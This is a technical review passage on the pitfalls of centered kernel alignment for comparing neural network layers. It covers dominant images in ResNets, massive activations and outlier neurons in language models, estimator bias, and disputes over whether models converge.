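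The heatmaps of small networks looked like a checkerboard because layers just after a residual connection resembled one another more than they resembled the layers in between. In wider or deeper networks, the large square of the block structure appeared, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. The square appeared in every training run, but its size and position varied. It also appeared in networks without residual connections.

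Whether the block structure appears depends on the size of the network relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on only part of CIFAR-10, narrower networks developed it too.

They traced the pattern to the first principal component. Inside the block, this component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Because CKA weights components by their eigenvalues, it then measures little more than the squared correlation between the layers' first components. Removing the first component from every layer nearly eliminated the block.

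Layers in the block were very similar to one another within a network, but very different from the corresponding layers of an otherwise identical network trained from another random seed. This was puzzling because, if the first component captured something important about the images, we would expect both networks to learn a similar one.

### Blue backgrounds and white backgrounds

The same three researchers answered this in 2022, in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. They looked at where each test image fell along the first component. Most images had small values, but a separate group had values that were sometimes orders of magnitude above the median. These images, the dominant datapoints, were the same throughout the block.

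The dominant images all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds in another with a different random seed. Networks trained on scans of lymph node tissue responded to clear pink backgrounds or large dark spots. The first components of two networks can disagree because different images dominate them.

To check that the background was responsible, Nguyen and colleagues filled a whole image with the color of a dominant image's top left pixel. These plain images produced even larger activations than the originals. The network with blue dominant images responded strongly to solid blue and much less to solid white, and the other network did the reverse.

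They then removed the images with the largest values along the first component and recomputed the heatmaps. Removing the top 10 percent erased the block in all three training runs they examined. In one run, removing 1 percent (100 of the 10,000 test images) was enough. Removing the same number of images at random would probably not erase the block, since the proportion of dominant images would stay about the same.

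The choice of HSIC estimator does not explain the block. Nguyen and colleagues used the debiased version, which does little to reduce the dominant images' effect on the score because those images' large activations point in similar directions.

A heatmap can also change little while the images that dominate it change. In a ResNet-110 trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), part of the pattern was visible after the first epoch, and the heatmap changed little after epoch 20. But the dominant images and the representations kept changing substantially until much later. A researcher who tracked only the heatmap would have concluded that these layers stopped changing early.

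The heatmaps also depend on the test images. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they kept their block structure on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes, but looked quite different on tissue scans.

### The same layers under different kernels

Nguyen and colleagues also recomputed the heatmaps of a ResNet-38 of normal width, a ResNet-38 ten times as wide, and a ResNet-164. They used the linear kernel, the cosine kernel, and RBF kernels with σ of 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10.

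The small network's heatmap looked much the same under every kernel, but the heatmaps of the wide and deep networks differed considerably between kernels, with particularly strong blocks under the linear kernel. This is because the kernels treat images with very large activations differently.

- The linear kernel multiplies lengths. If two images point in the same direction and are each ten times as long as a typical image, their similarity is about 100 times a typical image's similarity to itself.
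- The cosine kernel ignores length but not direction. It finds dominant images similar to one another and dissimilar to the rest, so their influence depends on how many there are. In one batch of 128 images, the wide network had 14 dominant images and the deep network had 2.
- The RBF kernel depends on distance. Dominant images are far from ordinary images, and usually far from one another as well, because they differ in length. Unless the bandwidth is wide, the kernel treats each of them as dissimilar to everything else.

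As a simplified example, suppose two layers process 128 inputs. The ordinary inputs have equal lengths and a participation ratio of 25. The dominant inputs are about ten times as long and all lie in one direction that the ordinary inputs don't use, with lengths that vary enough to distinguish them from each other. The two layers represent the dominant inputs the same way but have nothing else in common. Debiased CKA would then be roughly as follows.

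| Kernel | 14 dominant inputs | 2 dominant inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| RBF, σ = 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| RBF, σ = 1 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| RBF, σ = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Cosine | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Real neighboring layers share more than this, so their scores would be higher. But the calculation shows that the choice of kernel alone can make two layers look identical or unrelated. The RBF kernel matches the linear result at σ = 10 but differs greatly from it at σ = 1, a bandwidth that made hardly any difference in Alvarez's two-layer networks. Dominant inputs raise the eccentricity of the data, so the two kernels can disagree at bandwidths where they would otherwise match.

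Nguyen and colleagues then removed the dominant images and repeated the comparison. The large blocks disappeared under every kernel, and so did most of the differences between kernels. Most of the disagreement had therefore come from how much weight each kernel gave to a small group of images. The evidence is heatmaps compared by eye for one wide network and one deep one, so it doesn't show how often the kernels would disagree in other large networks.

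### Is the block an artifact?

The block structure comes from large activations that are a real property of the network. They persist through many layers, solid-color images can trigger them, and every kernel that Nguyen and colleagues tried was sensitive to them. Linear CKA correctly reflects that these layers share their strongest component. The block structure can look like a measurement artifact because it vanishes when a few images are left out, and because Davari and colleagues could remove it by retraining a network toward a different heatmap.

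For most of the test images, the layers are much less similar than the original heatmap suggests, so it would be wrong to conclude from the heatmap that the layers treat all images alike or that most of the layers are redundant.

In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues also found evidence of redundancy that did not depend on CKA. They trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy hardly improved from layer to layer inside the block. They also deleted groups of layers from the network one by one, keeping the residual connections. Deletions in the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block structure, but a larger effect in networks without one. They suggested that the block could indicate redundant modules.

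These tests measure what the layers contribute to the task, so they are better evidence of redundancy than the heatmap. Even so, each layer in the block transformed its input nonlinearly, since its ReLU neurons switched on and off about as often as those elsewhere in the network.

In a training experiment from the 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty that applied whenever the first principal component explained more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The block structure disappeared and accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the networks did not need such a large component to perform well. The table gives test accuracy in percent for some of the networks.

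| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 77.8 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, 10 times as wide | 95.7 | 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 | 74.0 | 75.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38, 10 times as wide | 80.5 | 81.1 |

A large network therefore doesn't need a dominant component to classify well. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may have changed training in other ways, so removing the component may not have caused the small gains.

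Other changes to training had similar effects. Randomly altering the colors of the training images reduced the block, as one would expect if it came from background colors. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of the network, eliminated it. Starting from a pretrained network or training on batches of 16 images instead of 128 also weakened it.

Networks trained from different random seeds also became more similar to one another with the penalty, Shake-Shake or pretraining. Earlier work found that large networks learn representations unique to each training run, but part of that difference may have been whether a network responded more strongly to blue or to white.

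### Outlier dimensions in language models

Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small image datasets and left language models for later work. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of extreme activation in language models: outlier dimensions, which are neurons with extreme values for most tokens, and massive activations, which occur only on particular tokens.

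CKA subtracts each neuron's mean, which leaves almost nothing of a neuron whose value is near 180 for every token. A neuron that is near 0 for most tokens and 180 for a few still has a very large variance after centering, so linear CKA gives it a lot of weight.

In the best-known study of outlier dimensions, *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured cosine similarity between tokens, not CKA. They examined GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, each with 768 neurons per layer. They drew 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia articles and split each pair's cosine similarity into the contributions of individual neurons.

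In the late layers of these models, one neuron often accounted for most of the average similarity, compared with about 0.1 percent if all neurons contributed equally. In XLNet's final layer, one neuron had a mean activation of 180, while the others averaged −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that neuron were constant at 180, it alone would give two unrelated tokens a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

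A constant would raise every similarity without changing which pairs are most similar, so Timkey and van Schijndel also deleted the top neurons and measured how much of the variation in the original similarities the remaining neurons explained.

| Model and layer | Share of average similarity from the top neuron | Variation explained without the top neuron | Variation explained without the top three |
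|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT's layer 11, deleting one neuron of 768 almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar.

The neurons that dominated cosine similarity had much less influence on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set one neuron at a time to zero and measured the change in the predicted words. Removing the dominant neurons from GPT-2 and XLNet had almost no effect. Many of these neurons responded strongly to periods or to the first token of the text.

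Deleting outlier dimensions could remove something the model uses to make predictions. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* finds that in the last layer these dimensions help models predict frequent words, and that a model can counteract them when such words don't fit the context.

### What standardizing changed

Timkey and van Schijndel then standardized each neuron to mean 0 and variance 1. To see whether this made cosine similarity more meaningful, they compared it with four published datasets in which people rated how similar or related pairs of words are.

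Standardizing improved the match with human ratings in almost every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. With raw activations, the last layers matched the ratings poorly, and researchers had taken such results to mean that late layers lose general information about word meaning. After standardizing, the late layers did about as well as the middle layers, or better, so they had kept this information, but a few neurons had obscured it.

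Subtracting the mean gave substantial gains in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because a few neurons there also had exceptionally high variance. Linear CKA already subtracts the mean, so it should be least reliable in layers like these. This is an inference from results on cosine similarity, and the effect of standardizing on CKA between language model layers remains largely unmeasured.

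Other results on cosine similarity suggest that the size of the problem depends on the model. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared the directions that represent negation in different languages. Extreme neurons substantially inflated the similarity between languages in two Gemma-3 models, but in Qwen and Llama models, removing the most extreme neuron changed the average similarity by at most 0.002. The study did not compute CKA.

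### The first token as a dominant datapoint

Massive activations resemble the dominant images more closely. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as periods, always in the same few neurons. They appear in early layers, persist through the middle layers and fade near the end.

The first token triggers massive activations because of its position. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models it tested, the first position produced them whatever the token was. A token in these models can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. The first token has no earlier tokens, so attention applies the same linear transformation to it in every text.

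Once such an activation has appeared, later layers hardly change it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, the length and direction of the affected token's vector stayed nearly constant through the following middle layers and were nearly the same for different texts. In the image networks, the block structure came from a strong component that many layers passed along.

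*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the middle layers of models with such large activations, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90 percent of the variance. In Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B, whose largest activations were only 30 to 40, it took hundreds of components to explain that much.

None of these results includes a CKA score, but the formula can be used to estimate one. Suppose a researcher compares two layers on all tokens from texts of 512 tokens each, and the first token of every text has a long activation vector in the same direction. The other tokens have a participation ratio of 25, and the layers are unrelated except in their response to the first token. If the first token's vector is 5 times as long as the others, CKA is about 0.06. At 10 times it is 0.49, and at 30 times it is 0.99, so one token in 512 could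 make otherwise unrelated layers look nearly identical.

The method of combining tokens also affects the score. Many studies average all the token vectors of a text into one vector (mean pooling). If every text has the same length and a nearly identical first token vector, that token adds almost the same constant to every average, and centering removes it. If the texts differ in length, the first token makes up a larger share of the average in shorter texts, so part of its effect remains after centering. Part of the effect of massive activations on periods also remains, because texts contain different numbers of periods.

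Leaving out special tokens may not remove massive activations from the comparison. Some models begin every text with a start-of-sequence token, which a researcher could drop. But Qwen3-4B has no such token, so the massive activation falls on whatever ordinary token comes first.

In other models, the start marker makes a large difference. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with the marker, and none without it. In the Gemma-3 models, removing the marker made them much smaller but did not eliminate them. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding the marker left their location unchanged in two LLaMA-2 models, but moved some of them onto the marker in Mixtral-8x7B. A paper might not mention whether its software adds a start marker, yet this could change a CKA heatmap.

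The Gemma models were also worse at predicting text without the marker, so it seems better to keep the marker in the input and exclude only its activations from the comparison.

### Removing 1 percent of the neurons

In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much extreme neurons affect CKA between language models. They wanted to train a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to imitate the internal activations of a larger one, Qwen3-4B, so they needed to know which layers of the two models correspond.

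Researchers used linear CKA to compare every layer of a small model with every layer of a large one, on tokens from 200 texts. Scores between the models' middle layers averaged 0.98, although the small model solved 24.5 percent of the problems on a mathematics test and the large one solved 82.9 percent. The scores were also too uniform to give much guidance on which layers to pair. Layers 1 to 15 of the small model all had the same best match, layer 6 of the large one.

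Yang and colleagues then removed the 1 percent of neurons with the largest average activations from each model, or 20 of 2,048 neurons in the small model and 25 of 2,560 in the large one. The largest average activations were about 50 times the median.

The claim that layer 6 corresponds to half of the small model depended on these neurons, which were about 1 percent of the total. Without them, the best matches were between layers at more similar relative depths. Even then, layers 16 to 26 of the large model were not the best match for any layer of the small one, and the score between the two models' last layers was only 0.38.

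The experiment does not show which kind of extreme activation was responsible. Yang and colleagues ranked neurons by their average absolute activation over all layers and tokens. That average can be large because a neuron's activation is always high or because it is enormous on a few tokens, and centering would correct only the first. Removing the first token of each text while keeping all the neurons would help distinguish these cases.

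Extreme neurons do not always hide the order of the layers. Yang and colleagues also compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained from the other. Both had neurons with average activations more than 30 times the median, yet their heatmap had a clear diagonal, with scores around 0.98.

Removing the extreme neurons helped in measuring similarity but not in training. When Yang and colleagues trained the small model to match the large one's activations in every layer, its score on the mathematics test fell sharply to 11.3 percent. Leaving the extreme neurons out of the training target lowered the score further, to 5.6 percent. These are single training runs, but they suggest the extreme neurons are not just noise.

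CKA computed without the extreme neurons also did not track performance. In two other training runs, the last layer's corrected CKA with the large model was 0.570 and 0.546, and the model with the lower CKA did better on the test, with 59.0 percent against 53.4.

Standardizing would be milder than deletion. Suppose three neurons out of 2,048 get nearly all their variance from one token in every 512. After standardizing, that token's value in each of the three neurons is still about 23 standard deviations from the mean. But the other 2,045 neurons now have the same variance as those three, so the token's whole vector is only about 1.3 times as long as a typical one. The first token would no longer dominate, unless it were also extreme in many other neurons. But the score would no longer be invariant to rotation.

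### High scores between language model layers

Other recent studies have based conclusions on high CKA scores without removing extreme neurons. In *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, Usama and Jung (2026) computed linear CKA between every pair of layers within each of 13 language models, using mean-pooled activations from 512 texts of 128 tokens each. They found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent pairs with a score of at least 0.8. They took this as evidence of redundancy throughout the network and used the similarity between layers to decide which to delete.

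The ratio of non-adjacent to adjacent pairs scoring at least 0.8 partly reflects how many pairs of each kind there are. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, which form 25 adjacent pairs and 300 non-adjacent ones. All 325 pairs scored at least 0.8, so the ratio of 12 is just 300 divided by 25, and the threshold can't identify which layers are redundant. In SmolLM3-3B, 590 of 630 pairs scored at least 0.8.

Deleting layers tests more directly whether they all do nearly the same thing. Usama and Jung removed half the layers of each model and briefly retrained the rest. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, perplexity rose from 10.1 to 54.6, which is hard to reconcile with that idea. Another method, which deletes the layers that change their input least, did worse, with a perplexity of 68.4.

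Their method beat this alternative on 12 of the 13 models, but this only weakly supports CKA, because on nine of the 13 the method grouped layers by cosine similarity instead. A direct comparison on Qwen2.5-7B used a simpler rule for choosing which layer to keep from each group. Grouping by cosine similarity gave a perplexity of 35.0, and grouping by CKA gave 48.9.

The exception was Mistral-7B, where pooling tokens mattered. There, 5 percent of the positions accounted for 68 percent of the variance across positions, compared with 14 to 16 percent in models with standard attention. When Usama and Jung computed CKA on individual tokens instead of averages, perplexity after deletion improved from 32.2 to 29.9, close to the alternative's 28.4. They attribute this to Mistral's attention mechanism, which limits how far back each layer can attend. Keeping the tokens separate also gives any massive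 activations more influence on the score, so the comparison can't show which positions carried useful information.

In *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, Mitra and Kumar (2026) compared Mistral-7B's activations for English sentences with those for their French and German translations, using only tokens that appear in both versions. The average CKA was even higher, at 0.9997 for both languages. They conclude that the model's representations of different languages really converge.

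A score that high could have several other explanations. Mitra and Kumar report no score with the first token or the most extreme neurons removed, so these could be responsible. A sentence pair needed only three shared tokens to qualify, and plain CKA can be high by chance with so few inputs. They may also have left out centering, since their formula doesn't include it and they describe their score as sensitive to translation (adding the same vector to every activation), which centered CKA is not. Without centering, a large mean activation common to both languages could by itself produce a score near 1. They also incorrectly state that CKA is unaffected by any invertible linear transformation.

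Earlier studies had used the cosine similarity of mean-pooled activations to argue that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar's main finding is that this measure rises with text length, because averaging more tokens cancels more of the variation and leaves the shared mean. In CodeLlama-7B, text length strongly predicted how close Python seemed to the other languages (standardized coefficient +0.86). With CKA, the coefficient was −0.37, and Python no longer looked like a hub.

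The choice of token can also push CKA to zero. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) used CKA to decide which layers of a model to fine-tune. For RoBERTa, it compared each layer's input with its output, using only the special token at the start of each text. At the input of the first layer, this token's vector is the same for every text, so centering turns the matrix into zeros. The first layer therefore had a similarity near 0 and seemed to be the most important. Yet including it in the fine-tuning changed average performance by less than 0.2 percentage points.

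## Sample size, layer width and the claim that models converge

Two unrelated layers usually still have a biased CKA above zero. This chance score rises with the number of directions across which the layers' variance is spread, and it falls as the number of inputs grows. Bigger models tend to have wider layers, so their CKA scores can rise with size even if the models aren't becoming more alike. Researchers disagree about how much of the evidence for convergence between models comes from this effect.

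### The score of two unrelated layers

Shuffling the rows of one layer makes it unrelated to another, because matching rows no longer belong to the same input, but it leaves the structure within each layer unchanged. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) derives the average CKA over all possible shuffles. Statisticians had already proved the same result for the RV coefficient, which is another name for linear CKA.

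Let $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ be the centered Gram matrices, and let $t_K$ and $t_L$ be the sums of their diagonal entries.

- A shuffle moves each diagonal entry of $\bar L$ to another place on the diagonal. Each diagonal position therefore holds $t_L/n$ on average.
- All the entries of a centered matrix add up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries of $\bar L$ add up to $-t_L$. There are $n(n-1)$ of these positions, and each holds $-t_L/(n(n-1))$ on average.
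- The diagonal of $\bar K$ adds up to $t_K$ and the rest of it to $-t_K$. The average overlap is therefore

$$\frac{t_Kt_L}{n}+\frac{t_Kt_L}{n(n-1)}=\frac{t_Kt_L}{n-1}$$

Shuffling doesn't change the norm of either matrix, and the diagonal sum divided by the norm is the square root of the participation ratio. So the average score is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}$$

For two layers like the reference layer, with 100 inputs and a participation ratio of 25, this is 25/99, or about 0.25. With 10,000 inputs and the same participation ratio it is 0.0025.

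However, the participation ratio may change as inputs are added. In a wide layer with many independent neurons, more inputs reveal more directions. If a layer has $d$ independent neurons of equal variance, its measured participation ratio is about $nd/(n+d)$, and two unrelated layers of this kind score about $d/(n+d)$. The score then depends on the number of neurons per input, $d/n$.

Width also inflates the score of layers that really are similar. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove that when two layers share part of their signal, biased CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the score would be with unlimited inputs. The table applies their model to layers whose CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs.

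| Neurons per input | Biased CKA, unrelated layers | Biased CKA, true value 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

With eight neurons per input, a score of 0.92 looks excellent, but unrelated layers would score 0.89.

### Leaving out the diagonal

With 100 inputs, 99 percent of the chance overlap comes from the diagonals of the two Gram matrices, which hold each input's similarity to itself. These entries are all positive and stay on the diagonal after any shuffle of the inputs, so their products add up. The off-diagonal entries can be positive or negative, so their products mostly cancel after a shuffle.

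Song and colleagues derived an estimator of HSIC that leaves out the diagonal, and Kornblith and colleagues adopted it for CKA. Write $\mathring K$ and $\mathring L$ for the uncentered Gram matrices with their diagonal entries set to zero, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\mathring K\mathring L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\mathring L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\mathring K\mathring L\mathbf 1\right]$$

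The first term multiplies the remaining entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The other two terms do the centering, using only off-diagonal entries. Debiased CKA uses this estimator in both the numerator and the denominator.

Debiased CKA can be negative. Shi and colleagues prove that it averages zero over all shuffles, so unless every shuffle gives zero, some must give a negative score. Biased CKA is never negative because the inner product of two valid centered Gram matrices can't be negative, but debiasing removes the diagonal, and the guarantee no longer holds without it. A slightly negative score means that the similarity is no greater than chance.

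Shi and colleagues also show that the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$ for $n$ inputs, regardless of layer width. This is 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.00014 for 10,000.

### Random matrices and brain recordings

Biased CKA does worst when there are far more measurements per image than images, as is often the case in neuroscience. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, first compared two matrices of random numbers with 1,024 rows each. One had 1,024 columns, and the other had between 10 and 250,000. An approximation they quote implies that biased CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 as the second matrix widens. Debiased CKA correctly showed no similarity at any width.

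They then compared two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with recordings from people looking at photographs. The recordings came from functional MRI (720 images) and magnetoencephalography (MEG; 1,854 images), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. As controls, they shuffled the recordings and replaced them with random numbers.

Biased CKA rose over the layers of both networks for real and shuffled recordings alike, so the rise does not by itself show that later layers are more like the brain. The real and shuffled scores were equal for MEG, and the real scores were only slightly higher for functional MRI. Debiased CKA was zero for both shuffled controls and for real MEG, and slightly positive for real functional MRI. The choice of estimator therefore reversed the conclusion for MEG, at least for the sensors and time window that Murphy and colleagues used.

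Shuffling the recordings removes any link with the images, so the rise across layers must come from the networks' own activations. The chance formula suggests that the later layers had higher participation ratios.

### The neurons are a sample too

Debiasing corrects for the limited number of inputs, but a brain recording also covers only a small fraction of the neurons in a region. Chun and colleagues (2025) address this second source of bias in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*.

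Xiong and colleagues explain that CKA scores are too low because the denominator is inflated. The denominator measures the overlap of each representation with itself, which includes the comparison of every neuron with itself, and these terms are too large. The numerator compares neurons from two different systems, so it has no such terms.

Recording only a small sample of neurons can greatly lower CKA. Suppose a brain region has a participation ratio of 25 across all its neurons, which have equal variance. Two researchers each record a different random sample, using as many images as they like. If each records 25 neurons, the CKA between the two recordings is about 0.51, although both come from the same region. With 100 neurons each it is about 0.81, and with 1,000 it is about 0.98.

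Chun and colleagues correct this by skipping every term in which the same neuron appears twice. The correction matters less for artificial networks, because a researcher can usually record all the neurons in a layer.

Neither correction makes CKA fully unbiased. Each HSIC term can be estimated without bias, but CKA divides one by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio is generally not the ratio of the averages. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA is unbiased in all cases. An estimator can reduce the bias, but this often increases random variation.

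### Noise that raises the score

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) show how the bias can affect an ordinary comparison in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They asked the language model Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions, averaged its activations over the 128 tokens it generated for each caption, and compared the averages with an image model's activations for the pictures. Debiased CKA was 0.41, compared with 0.18 when they used the prompt tokens instead.

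To test whether averaging raises the score simply by canceling noise, they added random noise to the averages. The noise lowered debiased CKA when the images and captions were correctly paired, but left it about the same when the pairs were shuffled and had no shared meaning to lose. Biased CKA rose with added noise.

The chance formula predicts this, because noise in all directions raises the participation ratio, which raises the score of unrelated representations. A researcher who used biased CKA could conclude that a noisier representation captures the images better.

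### The claim that models converge

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Part of their evidence comes from comparing vision models and language models trained on separate data, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Better language models arranged the captions more like the vision models arranged the pictures.

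Huh and colleagues measured convergence mainly by counting how many of each input's ten nearest neighbors are the same in both models. Other researchers have reported similar trends with CKA.

Gröger and colleagues give two reasons to doubt such trends. One is width, which ranged from 0.19 to 8 neurons per input across the language and vision models they compared. The other is the number of layers. Researchers often don't know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A model with more layers therefore has more chances to score high by luck.

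They prove that the expected highest score of unrelated models is at most

$$\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of layer pairs, $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ measures its random variation and $C$ is a constant. The formula assumes that all pairs have the same average chance score. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, so going from 4 pairs to 16,384 increases the second term by a factor of only 2.6.

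With 1,024 inputs, chance probably adds very little to the highest score. The standard deviation of a shuffled debiased score is about 0.0014, so chance would typically add only about 0.005 to the highest of a thousand pairs' scores. With biased CKA, choosing the highest score matters more because it favors layers with high participation ratios, which have the highest chance scores.

### Subtracting the chance level

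Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems with a procedure called null calibration. For a single pair of layers it works as follows.

1. Compute the score with the correct pairing of inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Put the real score and all the shuffled scores in order, and take the value 95 percent of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
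4. If the real score $s$ is at or below the threshold, report 0. Otherwise report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$.

The last step keeps a perfect score at 1. For two layers like the reference layer, the threshold would be about 0.27, so a biased CKA of 0.50 would become 0.32. The procedure also gives a p-value, the share of all scores, including the real one, that are at least as high as the real score.

A researcher who reports the highest score among many layer pairs has to compare it with shuffled scores selected in the same way. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model identically for all its layers, compute the score for every layer pair, and keep the highest. They repeat this with new shuffles and set the threshold from the highest scores. In their simulations, calibrating each layer pair separately and then choosing the best still inflated the result.

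On random data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons, calibrated scores for unrelated representations stayed at zero, and false alarms stayed at or below the intended 5 percent. The procedure can also correct the size of real similarities. In the earlier table, subtracting the chance score in this way brings 0.33, 0.63 and 0.92 back to about 0.25.

### Which trends survived

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of vision and language models on the same 1,024 pictures and captions. They paired language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision models from five families. For each of the 204 model pairs, they took the highest score over all layer pairs. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

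| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Shared neighbors, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbors, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The paper concludes that convergence in overall geometry largely disappears, while convergence in local neighborhoods remains. It calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, and presents it as a refinement of the original hypothesis. When language models were compared with video models, CKA likewise showed no trend with scale, but the overlap of nearest neighbors rose with larger video models.

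Calibration could hardly have affected the nearest-neighbor trend. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models share on average 10/1,023, or about 1 percent, of their ten nearest neighbors, regardless of layer width.

"Disappears" overstates the change, since a correlation of 0.45 remains. The size of the drop also depends on the models. On the 48 pairs that included the DINOv2 vision models, the correlation for linear CKA (which the paper lists there as the RV coefficient) fell from 0.92 to 0.31. All 204 pairs were significantly more similar than chance under both CKA and the nearest-neighbor measures, so the vision and language models do share some overall geometry. It is unclear whether they share more of it as the language models improve.

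### What the bandwidth showed about distances

At the bandwidth of 0.1 mentioned earlier, most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. Gröger and colleagues also tried RBF CKA with three wider bandwidths. At 5.0 and 2.0, the similarity was significant but no longer rose steadily with scale after calibration. At 0.5, it rose at first, then leveled off and fell slightly for the largest models.

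They take the result at a bandwidth of 0.1 to mean that models agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart the neighbors are. This seems too strong, because if every activation vector has length 1, as in Huh and colleagues' procedure, that bandwidth is narrow enough to make the Gram matrix nearly the identity. A null result under these conditions is weak evidence about local distances in general.

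*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether distances match between models. It takes the neighbors that both models share and gives each one less weight the more its distance differs between them. As the matching requirement became stricter, both the similarity and its trend with scale weakened.

But the stricter settings tolerate very little difference in distance. In the middle one, a neighbor whose distance differs by 1 percent gets a weight of 0.37, and in the strictest one, practically none. Networks could agree closely on distances and still fail at these settings. The most tolerant setting still gives a twofold difference a weight of 0.5, so it is a better measure of rough agreement.

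### The case against the correction

Shi and colleagues challenge the CKA result most directly, arguing that calibrating the highest score can itself remove a trend.

The layer pair with the highest chance score sets the threshold, and this need not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.40 and the highest chance score of any pair is 0.20. The calibrated score is then 0.25. Suppose a larger model's best pair scores 0.45 and its own chance score is still 0.20, but another pair has a chance score of 0.35. The calibrated score falls to 0.15, even though the best pair is farther above its own chance level than before.

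Shi and colleagues tested this with 17 vision models and four families of language models, on the same 1,024 pictures and captions. They measured the trend by the rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with each vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Parameters (billions) | Trend, raw | Trend, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 | 0.89 | −0.02 |
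| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the highest chance score of any layer pair. The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score rose about four times as fast as the threshold (0.024 against 0.0063 per doubling in size). When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the calibrated trend kept its direction in every family. They conclude that whether models converge in overall geometry remains an open question.

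This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the trend as settled, but it doesn't show that the trend exists. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA results rest on three model sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each layer pair before choosing the best. It still reversed, to −0.88, so the order of the two steps is not the whole explanation.

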